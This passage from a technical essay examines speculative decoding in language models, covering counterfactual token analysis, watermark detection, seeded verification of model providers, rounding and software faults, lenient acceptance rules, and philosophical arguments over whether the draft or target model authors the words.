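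In the example, the solo run agrees with the assisted run 59% of the time if it reuses the random number that picked the drafted token, and 38% of the time if it gets a fresh one. Nothing in the method makes either comparison the correct one, so the question "Would the target have written this word by itself?" often has no answer until someone specifies how the imagined run gets its random numbers.

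People who say the target model "would have written" a word may mean only that it might well have done so. That weaker claim follows from the proof, but it doesn't establish that the draft model made no difference to which word was written.

### An effect on the word and none on the odds

Cutting a well-shuffled deck leaves every hand as likely as it was before, so no one could tell from the results of a million games which decks had been cut. But in any one game, the cut usually changes which cards each player gets.

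Under speculative sampling, the draft model can determine whether a particular token is "some" or "often", but it doesn't affect the distribution of texts the system might produce. Switching to a different draft model therefore leaves every statistic of that distribution unchanged, including the frequency of each word, the average length of replies and the proportion of wrong answers.

Despite this influence, the draft cannot make any particular word more likely. To favour a word by choosing among drafts, an operator would have to look at the random numbers first. With the two drafts in the example, the operator could then raise A's share from 50% to 76%. But the choice of draft would depend on those numbers, which breaks a condition of the proof, and the text would no longer follow p.

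The acceptance rate is a poor measure of this influence. With shared noise, 79% of the draft's proposals in the example end up in the text, almost as many as with speculative sampling. A log of the run would list all of these tokens as drafted first, and yet none of them would have been different with another draft or with no draft. With speculative sampling, the choice of draft can affect both the accepted tokens and the replacements. Two systems can therefore have nearly the same share of drafted tokens and the same distribution of texts, while the draft makes a difference to individual words in only one of them. (Whether this should affect who counts as the owner of the words is a further question.)

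### Counterfactuals in causal modelling

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which puts observations, interventions and counterfactuals on different levels. An observational question about the system is how often A appears. An interventional question is how often A would appear if we installed another draft model. A counterfactual question is what a text that already has an A at one position would have had there with the other draft model.

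For speculative sampling, the observational and interventional answers are the same, because A appears with probability p(A) under every draft. An experimenter who replaces a component thousands of times and finds no change in the results would normally conclude that the component has no effect on them. Here, the draft does affect many of the individual tokens, even though it doesn't change how often each token appears.

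To answer counterfactual questions, researchers write each token as a function of the prompt, the model's probabilities and some noise. They work out which values of the noise could have produced the observed token, change the input they are interested in, and run the function again with that noise. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) does this with Gumbel noise, as in the race above. In one of its examples, a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If a change raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the rerun is certain to pick A again. This property, called counterfactual stability, seems reasonable because the change only made A more likely.

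The result depends on the noise model, though. Suppose the program instead picks A when a random number is below 0.6, and after the change picks A when it is above 0.3. The probability of A is still 0.6 before and 0.7 after. But every random number below 0.3 now gives B, so half of the original A's turn into B's. No amount of output text could show which of these two mechanisms a program uses. The literature calls this non-identifiability, and the paper deals with it by adopting the Gumbel model.

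*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that token-level counterfactuals of this type always increase the probability of the observed token. In the A/B/C example, q gives B a probability of only 20%, but when the target's race produces B, the draft's race over the same distances also produces B about 65% of the time. An analysis with Gumbel noise will therefore tend to find that another model "would have written the same word", and part of that finding comes from the noise model rather than from any similarity between the models.

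In a running service, the program determines the mechanism, so nobody has to assume one. Karvonen and colleagues report that most modern serving programs, including vLLM, sample with Gumbel noise. If the operator records the seed, anyone with the model can recompute what the target would have produced from that noise. For a service that uses speculative sampling, the same kind of record would show what another draft would have led to, but not what the target would have written with no draft, for the reason given above.

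### What a watermark detector picks up

One type of watermark can be used to measure the draft's effect on individual tokens. It replaces the sampler's random numbers with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, and the text still follows p when averaged over possible keys. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the words in a text fit them.

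In the Gumbel version, the winner of the race usually has a short distance to run, so its u is close to 1. The detector looks up u for each token in the text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − u). Ordinary text scores 1 per token on average, and watermarked text scores higher. The method is close to practical use. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models will watermark their text.

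A draft model complicates watermark detection because the program uses one set of keyed numbers for drafting and another for the target's draws. *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that each token in the finished text therefore has two candidate scores, only one of which carries the signal. Which one depends on whether the token was an accepted proposal from the draft model.

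*Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models* (Hu and Huang, 2024) proves that no scheme can guarantee both a full watermark and the highest acceptance rate for every pair of models. A watermark is full if, for each key, the text has exactly the distribution that the watermarked target would have had alone. In the Gumbel version, this leaves only one permissible token at each position, the winner of the target's own race, so the sampler can keep a proposal only if it is that token. The same restriction applies to shared noise but not to speculative sampling. As with the four rules, the conflict arises because the system has to let the draft influence which token appears in order to accept as many proposals as possible. Hu and Huang offer one scheme that preserves the watermark and another that preserves the speed.

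The conflict looks less severe if we don't require each token to be the one that the target alone would have produced from the key. In ordinary speculative sampling, the acceptance test uses a random number independent of the key, so even the holder of the key cannot calculate which proposals were accepted. The scheme that He and colleagues propose derives that number from the key as well, so the key and the two models' probabilities determine every token. The scheme keeps the highest possible acceptance rate and reaches the maximum on a graded measure of how strongly the text depends on the key. Hu and Huang's theorem still stands, because the scheme doesn't guarantee that each token matches the target's own choice under that key.

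He and colleagues tested this on 1,000 watermarked answers per condition, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama as the target and a 68-million-parameter draft model. A detector that used the acceptance number to guess where each token came from found more watermarked texts than one that guessed from the average acceptance rate. An ideal detector, which always used the correct score, did better still, although the difference was small by 200 tokens. Both results show that knowing a token's origin helps someone with the key detect the watermark. The key therefore provides some evidence about which tokens were drafted that the text alone does not.

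Liu, Wan and colleagues ran the most direct test of the draft's influence. They kept the target (a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5), the key and the prompts fixed and varied only the draft's size and temperature. They measured how often a detector recognised watermarked passages of 64 and 128 tokens, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts. Changing the draft moved the detection rate by 12 to 22 percentage points under Hu and Huang's speed-preserving scheme and by 6 to 11 points under a version of He and colleagues' scheme. It moved the rate by at most 1 point under Liu, Wan and colleagues' own scheme, which for a single draft is the same as the shared-noise race.

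The researchers were testing their own method against competitors, but the ordering is the one expected from the rules. The experiment is also consistent with the claim that the draft has no effect on any statistic of the text alone, because a detection rate depends on both the text and the key. The draft can change how the two are related without changing the distribution of the text.

Keeping the text independent of the draft becomes harder when the system considers several drafts at once. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (Rowan, Phan and Khisti, 2025) extends shared noise to this case, but with a weaker guarantee. Its method picks each new token using only the drafts that still match the text, so the next token can depend on which drafts have dropped out. Liu, Wan and colleagues tie the noise to the preceding text instead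 of to particular drafts. In their scheme, the draft can influence how many tokens a round yields but, given that number, not which tokens they are. Extra drafts also recover some speed. On news summaries, going from two to eight raised the average number of accepted tokens per round from 2.80 to 3.41.

### Replaying a run from its seed

A second body of evidence comes from tests of whether a provider is running the model it advertises. Some of these tests compare distributions. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that compares a collection of the provider's answers with a collection from a trusted copy of the model. Another takes one answer from the provider for each prompt and typically 100 from the trusted copy, and checks whether the provider's words rank where they should. An exact speculative decoder should pass both tests, whichever draft model it uses, because the draft model doesn't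 change the distribution being tested.

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, instead compares each of the provider's tokens with the one the trusted model would have chosen using the same random seed. To find that token, the verifier runs the trusted model over the provider's text and regenerates the Gumbel noise from the seed. If the provider's token is different, the verifier records how far its score falls below that of the expected token. Rounding can cause individual mismatches, so the verifier averages over many tokens. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

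In one experiment, they generated text with the correct model and settings but the wrong seed. This text follows exactly the right distribution, so comparing distributions cannot distinguish it from honest text. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR distinguished the two with a score of 0.87 after 10 tokens and 0.9999 after 100, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Text from a version of the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits was harder to recognise, with a score of 0.98 after 100 tokens, even though its distribution is different.

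Text produced by speculative sampling would presumably fail this check as well, because speculative sampling does not use the target's noise to select most tokens. Karvonen and colleagues sketch an extension to handle this, in which the server would record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or the extra token after a fully accepted draft. The verifier would run both models over the text and check each token according to its type. They did not test this, partly because their version of vLLM did not support speculative decoding.

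The extension is only a sketch, but it shows how much information each question requires. Computing the probability of a text requires only the target model. Confirming that a particular run of speculative sampling produced the text also requires the draft model, the random seed and a record of what happened to each proposal. With shared noise, the target model and the seed should be enough for this confirmation, because the target's race alone determines the token.

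Greedy decoding needs no seed, so it is convenient for checking public services. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B and compared about 500,000 tokens per company with the output of their own copy. Output from one company, Groq, was close to that of the full-precision model. This is good evidence about which target model Groq was running, but it can't show whether a draft model proposed the tokens, because with greedy matching the text would have been the same either way.

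## When the large model accepts words it would seldom choose

The proof that the output follows the target model's distribution assumes exact arithmetic and a correct program. Real systems round their arithmetic, and their programs sometimes have bugs. Some engineers also deliberately loosen the acceptance check so that more drafted tokens pass. The target still scores every drafted token, but the text no longer follows the target's distribution.

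### Rounding

Chen and colleagues claim that speculative decoding preserves the target model's distribution only up to rounding differences, or "within hardware numerics". Rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic, and a verification pass may add numbers in a different order from a one-token pass because it works on larger blocks of them. This usually has no visible effect. But if the target's top two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one greedy decoding outputs, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

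Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured how often this happens with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, in a number format that keeps only 8 significant bits. They ran 150 prompts greedily, first one token at a time and then with four drafted tokens per verification pass. The 128-token outputs differed for 90 of the prompts. Repeating the one-token run on 60 prompts gave identical text, so the differences came from the verification passes. The two outputs always first differed at a position where the target's top two scores were at most 0.25 apart, while the median gap over all positions was 3.12. Most differences changed only the wording. In all 52 multiple-choice answers where the text changed and both versions named an option, they named the same one.

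When Khan and Kumar R compared both runs with a more precise copy of the model, the verification pass had a different top token from the copy at 24 of 5,380 positions, and the one-token run at 34. The discrepancy between the two runs disappeared when they gave every pass the same width by putting filler tokens in the unused places. Text generated with and without drafts was then identical on all 100 prompts, although 66 of those texts still differed from the one-token version. The text that the target writes alone therefore depends slightly on how the program runs the target.

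Greater numerical precision also helps the outputs match. In *FACT* (2026), speculative and ordinary decoding agreed at all 52,224 tested positions with 32-bit numbers, and at 12,672 of 12,800 with a 16-bit format. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) reports that 94% of 2,700 speculative generations matched ordinary greedy output exactly. When the output for a prompt diverged, it did so at the same position and to the same token whichever drafter was used, so rounding doesn't seem to shift the text towards tokens the drafter rates as more likely.

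With sampling, rounding changes p itself very slightly. As *HybridSpec* (2026) points out, the two output distributions then agree only approximately.

### Audits of the software

vLLM's documentation describes its speculative decoding as lossless up to these limits. It lists tests that check that the sampler's output converges to the target model's distribution and that greedy decoding produces the same text with and without a draft model. Independent audits have found that other programs do much worse.

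Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, tested two research systems, BSP and DSD, that handle several texts at once. They compared each system's greedy output with the target model's own, using three pairs of models. DSD reproduced at most 0.2% of the texts exactly, and BSP at most 3.5%. Some outputs just repeated a single word. DSD drew the last token of each round from the draft model instead of the target, and BSP left rejected tokens in the KV cache. Both systems' developers had reported competitive speeds.

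The widely used programs did far better. An older version of vLLM matched its own non-speculative output on 97% of texts with the model Vicuna and 66% with Qwen3. SGLang matched on 70% and 48%, and a mode designed to remove rounding differences raised those figures to 85% and 51%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the mismatches come from rounding. This is convincing for Vicuna but less so for Qwen3, where the mode barely helped.

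A later test of vLLM on an Nvidia H100 chip is more reassuring. With software that keeps rounding independent of how many requests run together, all 80 texts matched. Without it, processing several requests together changed 14 of the 80 texts even with no draft model, and 18 with one.

Greedy tests cannot detect every fault in sampling, so Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*, compared probabilities. They studied logits processors, which adjust a model's scores, for example to forbid certain words or stop a reply from ending too early. Their main test models had vocabularies of only 7 or 10 tokens, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every possible output. For each of 26 configurations of two programs, Transformers and llama-cpp-python, they drew 200,000 outputs with speculative decoding and 200,000 without it.

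Ding and colleagues confirmed two faults. In llama-cpp-python, the processor that enforces a minimum length counted drafted tokens before the sampler had accepted them, so it could allow a reply to end too soon. In Transformers, some processors kept a memory of drafts that the sampler later rejected. With one prompt and a trained model, turning on speculative decoding changed the probability of a particular first-token outcome by at least 60 percentage points. They had selected that prompt in a pilot, so the result doesn't indicate how common such a large effect is.

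When the program is correct, the draft model can change individual words but not their probabilities. Here it changed the probabilities too. The target model's raw scores were correct, but the draft's proposals affected the adjusted probabilities that the sampler used to check them.

### Lenience

Exactness can also depend on a setting. *HybridSpec* notes that SGLang applies the exact rule with its default acceptance thresholds, but operators can change them.

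Leviathan and colleagues describe a simple way to loosen the check in an appendix to their 2023 paper. They multiply q(x) by a lenience parameter l, between 0 and 1, before comparing it with p(x). The sampler then keeps a drafted token with probability

min(1, p(x)/(l·q(x))).

At l = 1 this is the standard rule. In the example with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the standard rule only ever rejects A. With l = 0.5, the sampler compares 0.35 with A's target probability of 0.5 and always keeps A too, so the text follows q, the draft's distribution. The target scores every token and the sampler accepts them all, but removing the target at this position would not change the probabilities.

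If q equaled p, the standard rule would accept every proposal, and text generated without the check would still follow the target's distribution exactly. Passing the target's check is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a text to follow the target's distribution.

Lenience guarantees that no token appears with a probability above p(x)/l. At l = 0.1, a token that the target gives one chance in a million can appear at most ten times in a million. There is no matching lower limit. Suppose l is 0.2, the target gives A 50% and C 20%, and the draft always proposes C. The sampler then keeps C every time, which is five times the target's probability and exactly at the limit, and A never appears.

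The guarantee also weakens over longer passages because it applies to each token separately. At l = 0.5, a ten-token phrase could be up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable as it would be under the target model.

The speed figures, from 2022, are for English-to-German translation with T5-XXL as the target and T5-small as the draft. Lowering l from 1 to 0.5 raised the acceptance rate from 0.62 to 0.71 and the estimated speedup from 2.5 to 3.1 times. At l = 0.1, the acceptance rate was 0.84 and the estimated speedup was 5 times. Leviathan and colleagues argue that some lenience may be reasonable because two models of the same design, trained on the same data, would also differ slightly. Their argument supports tolerating differences of about that size, but the researchers don't measure those differences or report translation quality for the lenient versions.

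Greedy decoding needs a different version, because p gives every token but one a probability of zero. The sampler can instead use the probabilities from before the others are set to zero, and accept any token with at least l times the top token's probability. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake.) With l = 0.5, the sampler would accept B in the example, since 0.3 is more than half of 0.5, although the target would never choose B under greedy decoding.

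### Typical acceptance and speculative cascades

Medusa, a system that Cai and colleagues published in 2024, adds extra output layers to the target to do the drafting. Its optional check, typical acceptance, ignores q and keeps a drafted token if

p(x) > min(ε, δ·e^(−H)),

where H is the entropy of p, a measure of how widely the target spreads its probability, and ε and δ are settings. When many continuations are plausible, H is high and the threshold falls. Cai and colleagues reported speedups of 2.3 to 3.6 times for the version of Medusa in which they also retrained the target.

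With ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.3, the threshold in the example is 0.09, so A, B and C all pass. A draft that always proposed C would produce only C's. The rule excludes tokens that are very unlikely under the target, but it doesn't control how often the others appear.

In an ordinary cascade, a small model answers the easy requests and passes the hard ones to a large model. Speculative cascades, which Narasimhan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2024, make this choice token by token. At each position, a deferral rule combines p and q into a new distribution, π, and the system runs speculative sampling with π in place of p. One such rule uses the draft's distribution unless the target's top probability exceeds the draft's by a margin that grows with the distance between p and q. In experiments with Gemma and T5 models, speculative cascades gave better trade-offs between speed and quality than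 either ordinary cascades or standard speculative decoding.

In the example, the draft's top probability is 0.7 and the target's is 0.5, so π equals q. The proof from the standard method still applies, so the output follows π exactly. A developer could truthfully call such a system exact, but only relative to a distribution that is partly the draft's.

### Judge Decoding

In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard check rejects too many good words. They tested complete answers from GPT-4o, a strong model, and found that Llama 3.1 405B would accept only about two tokens on average before the first rejection under greedy decoding. The answers were good, but Llama would have worded them differently.

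Their alternative uses the target's internal vectors. When they forced the 405B model to begin an answer with "The capital of France is Berlin", it went on to write that it was joking and that the answer was Paris. This suggested that the vector the model computes when it processes a wrong token contains information about the mistake. They collected 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, marked the mistakes by hand, and trained a classifier with about 16,000 parameters on the vectors, leaving the target unchanged. When the system runs, it keeps a drafted token if either the classifier or the standard check accepts it.

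With an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the draft model, the average accepted length rose from 6.3 tokens per round to 19.7, so about 95% of the text came from the draft. In optimised software, the system ran 3.9 times as fast as the 405B model alone, compared with 1.8 times under the standard check. Its accuracy on the benchmarks was almost the same as the large model's. Bachmann and colleagues also tried accepting any token among the target's five most probable, but this scored hardly better than the draft model alone, so the classifier was evidently using more than a token's rank.

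The classifier worked less well on unfamiliar tasks. After the researchers removed all coding examples from its training data, the two models together scored 80.4% on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 86.6% for the target alone and 71.3% for the draft alone. The researchers also warn that the classifier might accept unsafe text from a badly behaved draft even if the target would never produce it, a risk they did not investigate thoroughly.

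In one respect, this check is more like an editor's reading than the standard check, because it depends on whether a word is right and not only on how probable it was. But what counts as right depends partly on the people who marked the mistakes, and the method does not guarantee that the text follows the large model's distribution, p. A stricter check of content can therefore leave the text further from p.

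### How far the text is from the target's distribution

Total variation distance, which gave the minimum rejection rate, also measures how far a looser rule moves the text's distribution away from p. The table gives each rule's results on the example, first with the original draft and then with a draft that always proposes C. It leaves out Judge Decoding, whose results depend on the classifier. After a rejection, the lenient versions draw from the usual residual distribution.

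| Rule | Text with the original draft (A, B, C) | Distance from p | Text when the draft always proposes C | Distance from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative sampling | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 |
| Lenience, l = 0.85 | 0.588, 0.256, 0.156 | 0.09 | 0.478, 0.287, 0.235 | 0.04 |
| Lenience, l = 0.5 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.375, 0.225, 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Typical acceptance, threshold 0.09 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8 |
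| Speculative cascade, rule above | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8 |

The target scores every drafted token in all ten cases, but the distance ranges from 0 to 0.8. The phrase "the target's own" would apply equally to all ten cases if it meant only that the target had checked the words, but if it means that the words follow the target's distribution, it applies fully to the first row and only partly to the others.

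Small distances at single positions can add up over a reply. A distance of 0.01 at each position could mean that 1% of the tokens are ones the target would never produce, and then almost every 500-token reply contains at least one. If the system instead shifts one percentage point of probability between two equally likely tokens each time, the distance between the distributions of whole replies is only about 0.18.

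Measuring the distance from p directly is practical only for small vocabularies, and even a perfect sampler will not score exactly zero on a finite sample. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* reports a test in which a correct speculative sampler measured 0.00375 from its target and direct sampling measured 0.00346. Bachmann and colleagues instead report benchmark accuracy, which does not measure this distance. A large distance from p does not necessarily make a text worse, and with a draft model as strong as GPT-4o it might make the text better.

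## Generating, checking and owning the words

With an exact checking rule, the text follows the target's distribution perfectly, and it is tempting to conclude that the target wrote it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa come close to this when they call the frontier model the one that "composes the answer", while smaller models "draft tokens ahead". The reasoning behind such a description might go like this:

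1. The text has the same distribution as text that the target would produce alone.
2. Whatever preserves that distribution preserves authorship.
3. So the target is the sole author, just as it is when it runs alone.

Step 1 is the theorem. Step 3 takes for granted that the target is the author of what it produces alone. Many people would dispute that, but if they are right, the draft is not what stands in the way. Almost everything therefore depends on step 2. (None of the philosophers and sociologists discussed below was writing about speculative decoding, so the applications to it are not their own.)

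### Two writers with the same habits

Suppose two newspaper columnists, Nora and Ivy, have such similar habits that, on any topic, each is exactly as likely as the other to write any given column. On Monday Nora writes the column while Ivy is on holiday. The column has the distribution that either of them would have given it, so step 2 makes each of them the sole author. They can't both be the sole author, and anyone who knows what happened on Monday will say that Nora wrote it.

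A defender could answer that models differ from people in this respect. When two servers run copies of the same model, users credit both sets of replies to that model. If a model is just the probabilities it assigns, then two models that always assign the same probabilities are one author. But this argument applies only if the draft and target models match everywhere, in which case the target would be unnecessary.

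A more promising repair could add a causal condition to step 2, so that a text belongs to the target if it follows the target's distribution because of the target's probabilities. This would exclude Monday's column, which Ivy's habits did not affect, but include speculatively decoded text, since the program computes p and uses it to accept or replace tokens.

Suppose Ivy comes back and checks Nora's columns using the speculative sampling rule. The ratio p/q is always 1, so Ivy passes every column unchanged. This is still a real check, because Ivy would reject some columns and write replacements if Nora's habits drifted. The repaired step 2 therefore implies that Ivy alone authored columns that Nora thought up and typed and that Ivy never changed. Ivy may have some claim as an editor, but she is not the sole author.

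### A typist who strikes keys at random

Other cases favour the checker. Few people would call a draft that picks tokens at random an author.

How the check works matters, though. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only 100 are possible continuations, all equally likely, speculative sampling keeps about one in a thousand of the typist's random proposals. It replaces the rest with tokens drawn from the residual distribution, which in this case is identical to p. The typist has contributed almost nothing, so the example doesn't test much.

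Textbook rejection sampling, which Leviathan and colleagues describe in an appendix, provides a better test. In its repeating form, the program never draws a replacement for a rejected token, but takes new proposals from the draft until one passes. The typist then produces about 1,000 tokens for each one that the program keeps, or half a million for a 500-token reply. The reply follows p exactly, and the typist typed every word in it. The typist still isn't the author, because "stairs" was no more likely to be typed than any other token, and everything that distinguishes the reply from noise came from p.

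Ivy checks Nora's columns, and the target model filters the typist's output. In both cases, the text follows the checker's distribution, and the other party supplied every word. Yet the checker seems to be an editor in one case and an author in the other. Neither the distribution nor the share of drafted words can explain this difference, so authorship must depend on something else.

### Who produced the word first

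The most obvious reason to credit Nora is that the words came from her. By this standard, every accepted token comes from the draft model, which is how Leviathan and colleagues count them in a comment in their algorithm.

But producing a token first is weak evidence of being its source. When the draft and target models share noise, the target would have produced the same tokens anyway, so the draft has a weaker claim to be their source than it does under speculative sampling.

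A drafter can be the first to propose words that came from somewhere else, for example when it copies repeated passages. Leviathan and colleagues give the example of a request to rewrite a story with a different ending. If the opening paragraphs stay the same, their source is the person who wrote the story, whether the copying routine or the target model reproduced them.

Origination therefore supports crediting the draft model with a word only to the extent that the model does more than type at random or copy. A small language model does much more. If it gives "stairs" a probability of 25%, it is 25,000 times as likely to produce the word as the random typist is, because training has fitted it to how people continue such sentences.

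### Ready to intervene

The target model may contribute to a token even when it accepts that token unchanged. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a reason to think so in "The Problem of Action" (1978), which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*. Frankfurt argued that a movement counts as an action if the person guides it while it happens. He was opposing the view that it counts as an action because of what caused it, such as a suitable belief and desire.

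His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver may never adjust anything because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. The car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and in a position to do so.

On this account, the target model guides the accepted tokens as the driver guides the car. The draft model produces the tokens, and the target's check would have corrected them if they had gone wrong. This holds for a run of five accepted tokens and even for Ivy's unaltered columns. It wouldn't hold if the check were so lenient that it could never reject anything, because the target would then be like a driver whose steering wheel isn't connected to the car.

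The analogy is close for greedy decoding, where the sampler replaces anything other than the target's top token, but looser for sampling. In the example with the tokens A, B and C, the sampler rejects only A, the target's most probable token, and always keeps C, its least probable one. This is like a driver who sometimes brakes at the speed she likes best, because the car reaches it too often, and never brakes at the speed she likes least. She is controlling an average over many journeys, whereas Frankfurt's account is about the particular movement as it occurs.

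The account also requires an agent. A person's pupils widen in dim light to compensate for the change, but this isn't something the person does. Frankfurt therefore distinguished movements that the agent guides from movements guided by a mechanism that we can't identify with the agent. The sampler's corrections might be the target's guidance if the target is an agent, but otherwise they are more like a thermostat's corrections. The example of the coasting car doesn't settle which they are.

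Readiness to intervene is also too common to establish authorship on its own. Manohararajah and Thangarasa describe small guard models that screen a large model's replies for safety while it generates them. A guard is ready to stop a dangerous reply but usually doesn't have to, and nobody credits it with writing the harmless ones. The target has a better claim than a guard because, besides being ready to intervene, it has probabilities that supply the replacements and determine how often each word appears.

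### The intervener who never has to act

Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The paper, published nine years before his example of the coasting driver, also describes a person who stands ready and does nothing, but there Frankfurt gives the credit to someone else.

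In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were going to decide against it, Black would make him do it, perhaps by threats, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the act, but Frankfurt still holds him fully responsible because "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence".

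If the draft is Jones and the target is Black, the accepted tokens belong to the draft. The draft proposed "stairs" on its own. The check might have removed a different word, but that possibility played no part in producing this one. The target doesn't need to be an agent for the comparison to hold, since Frankfurt notes that a machine or a natural force could take Black's place.

A much more important difference is that Jones has reasons, while the draft model samples from a probability distribution. The 1969 article is about blame and praise, and nobody proposes to blame or praise the draft model. Black also does nothing, whereas the target model runs a verification pass in every round, and no token enters the text without the result of that pass.

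The text can be what it would have been "without Black's presence" only up to a point. If an engineer removed the target and let the draft run alone, the tokens accepted at the very start of a reply would stay the same. But with five drafted tokens per round, the target supplies the sixth token at the latest, either as a replacement or as the extra token. The draft then continues a text that it might never have reached alone, so even the tokens accepted after that point depend on what the target contributed earlier.

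Di Nucci considers a version of the story that resembles this alternation. Black grabs the wheel just long enough to make the car take the right exit, and Jones drives the rest of the way. Di Nucci replies that Jones would tend to turn back towards his original destination, so Black would have to keep intervening, which amounts to driving the car himself. At an acceptance rate of 80% and five tokens per draft, the sampler rejects a token in about two rounds out of three, so the target model also intervenes often. But the draft model has no original destination to return to, and after "light" it predicts what would follow "light".

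Di Nucci mainly argues that Frankfurt's two articles are incompatible. If acting requires guidance, Jones doesn't act at all once Black controls his brain. Jones would then not have done the same thing if Black had stepped in, so the 1969 example fails. In a footnote, Di Nucci adds that the guidance view seems to make Black a participant even when he never steps in, because he can still correct Jones. Applied to speculative decoding, this would give the target model a share in producing every accepted token, without necessarily denying the draft model a share.

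Whether or not the articles conflict, the examples differ in a way that helps here. Gravity moves the car, and because gravity isn't an agent, the driver has no rival for the credit. Jones is an agent, and he gets the credit that Black might otherwise have claimed. A random typist or a bigram table is like gravity, so when one of them produces the draft, it seems right to say that the target guides the text. A small language model is harder to treat that way. T5-small and T5-XXL have the same architecture and differ mainly in size, so anyone who thinks the larger one can act, in whatever sense, needs a reason to think the smaller one can't.

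### Making combinations and choosing among them

A third ground for authorship is selection. Dennett's *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978) quotes the poet Paul Valéry: "It takes two to invent anything." One makes up combinations and the other chooses among them, and Valéry attributes what people call genius much more to the one who chooses.

Dennett turns this into a model of how one person makes decisions. When someone faces an important choice, a partly random process generates considerations. The person rejects some as irrelevant and reasons from the rest. In his example, a philosopher finishing her dissertation has to choose between jobs at Swarthmore and the University of Chicago. Six considerations occur to her, and she takes the Swarthmore job. Then a seventh occurs to her that would have led her to choose Chicago. Dennett thinks the model helps explain why people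 feel that they make their own decisions and are not just the place where causes meet. He follows Valéry in locating invention in "the intelligent selection from among randomly generated candidates".

This fits the random typist well. The typist makes the combinations and the target's probabilities determine which are chosen, so the target has the better claim to the words. In Dennett's model one person does both jobs, which leaves open whether a draft and a target would be two parties or parts of one.

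Selection can also be slight. Dennett (2001), in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, imagines that Dr Frankenstein builds a monster called Spakesheare, which writes a play, *Spamlet*. If the text was already in the monster's memory, Frankenstein is the author, and the monster's claim is hardly better if it only ran a stored text through a spell-checker. Once it starts replacing poorly chosen words, its copy-editing begins to turn into serious authorship. If Frankenstein gave it only a stock of memories and a desire to write, and it did most of the searching itself, the play is largely the monster's. Dennett does not object to counting machines as authors, and in his view Deep Blue, not the IBM team that built it, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

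Dennett describes each party's part in the search through all possible texts as measurable. He doesn't calculate it for a single token, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a random typist produces "stairs" with probability 0.00001, the draft gives it 0.25 and the target gives it 0.4. The draft makes the word 25,000 times as likely as the typist would, and the target's check makes it another 1.6 times as likely. If the typist were the draft, the target would have to supply the whole factor of 40,000. When Ivy checks Nora's columns, the checker's factor is 1. By this measure, most words from a good draft are mainly the draft's work, with small adjustments by the target.

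The measure is limited because it counts only the difference the check made. The target computed 0.4 from the text so far, without using the draft's 0.25, and would have computed the same figure with any draft. A teacher who solves every problem before marking a pupil's paper has done more than tick the right answers, although the paper is still the pupil's. People tend to credit the target because of everything it computed, or the draft because the target changed so little of the draft's work, and the mathematics supports both observations.

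Dennett notes that a small change sometimes takes a text in a completely different direction, and this applies to both models. The single replacement "light" changed why the keeper was climbing the stairs, and the rest of the reply will follow from that. A count of replaced words would not measure this effect, whichever model the count favoured.

Speculative sampling also differs from what Valéry described. His chooser recognises the value of what the other person offers, whereas the sampler compares two probabilities using a random number, and its decision depends partly on how likely the draft model was to propose that word. Valéry's chooser also needs to be offered something, just as Dennett's philosopher couldn't weigh the seventh consideration until it occurred to her. The target model doesn't depend on the draft in this way, because words that the draft never proposes still appear as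 replacements, exactly as often as p requires. The target is therefore less like Valéry's chooser and more like a second writer who could have written the whole text more slowly.

### Three answers to "whose words?"

The word "author" may cover too many roles at once, as the sociologist Erving Goffman thought "speaker" did. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), he divides the speaker into three roles. The animator, which he calls "the talking machine", produces the sounds. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they mean.

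Usually one person fills all three roles, but Goffman also mentions interpreters who translate a speech that someone else wrote for a politician. The interpreter produces the sounds the audience hears, the speechwriter chose the original words, and the politician is bound by them. Sidnell, in *Reframing Footing*, takes this division to be the core of a concept that otherwise covers an almost bewildering range.

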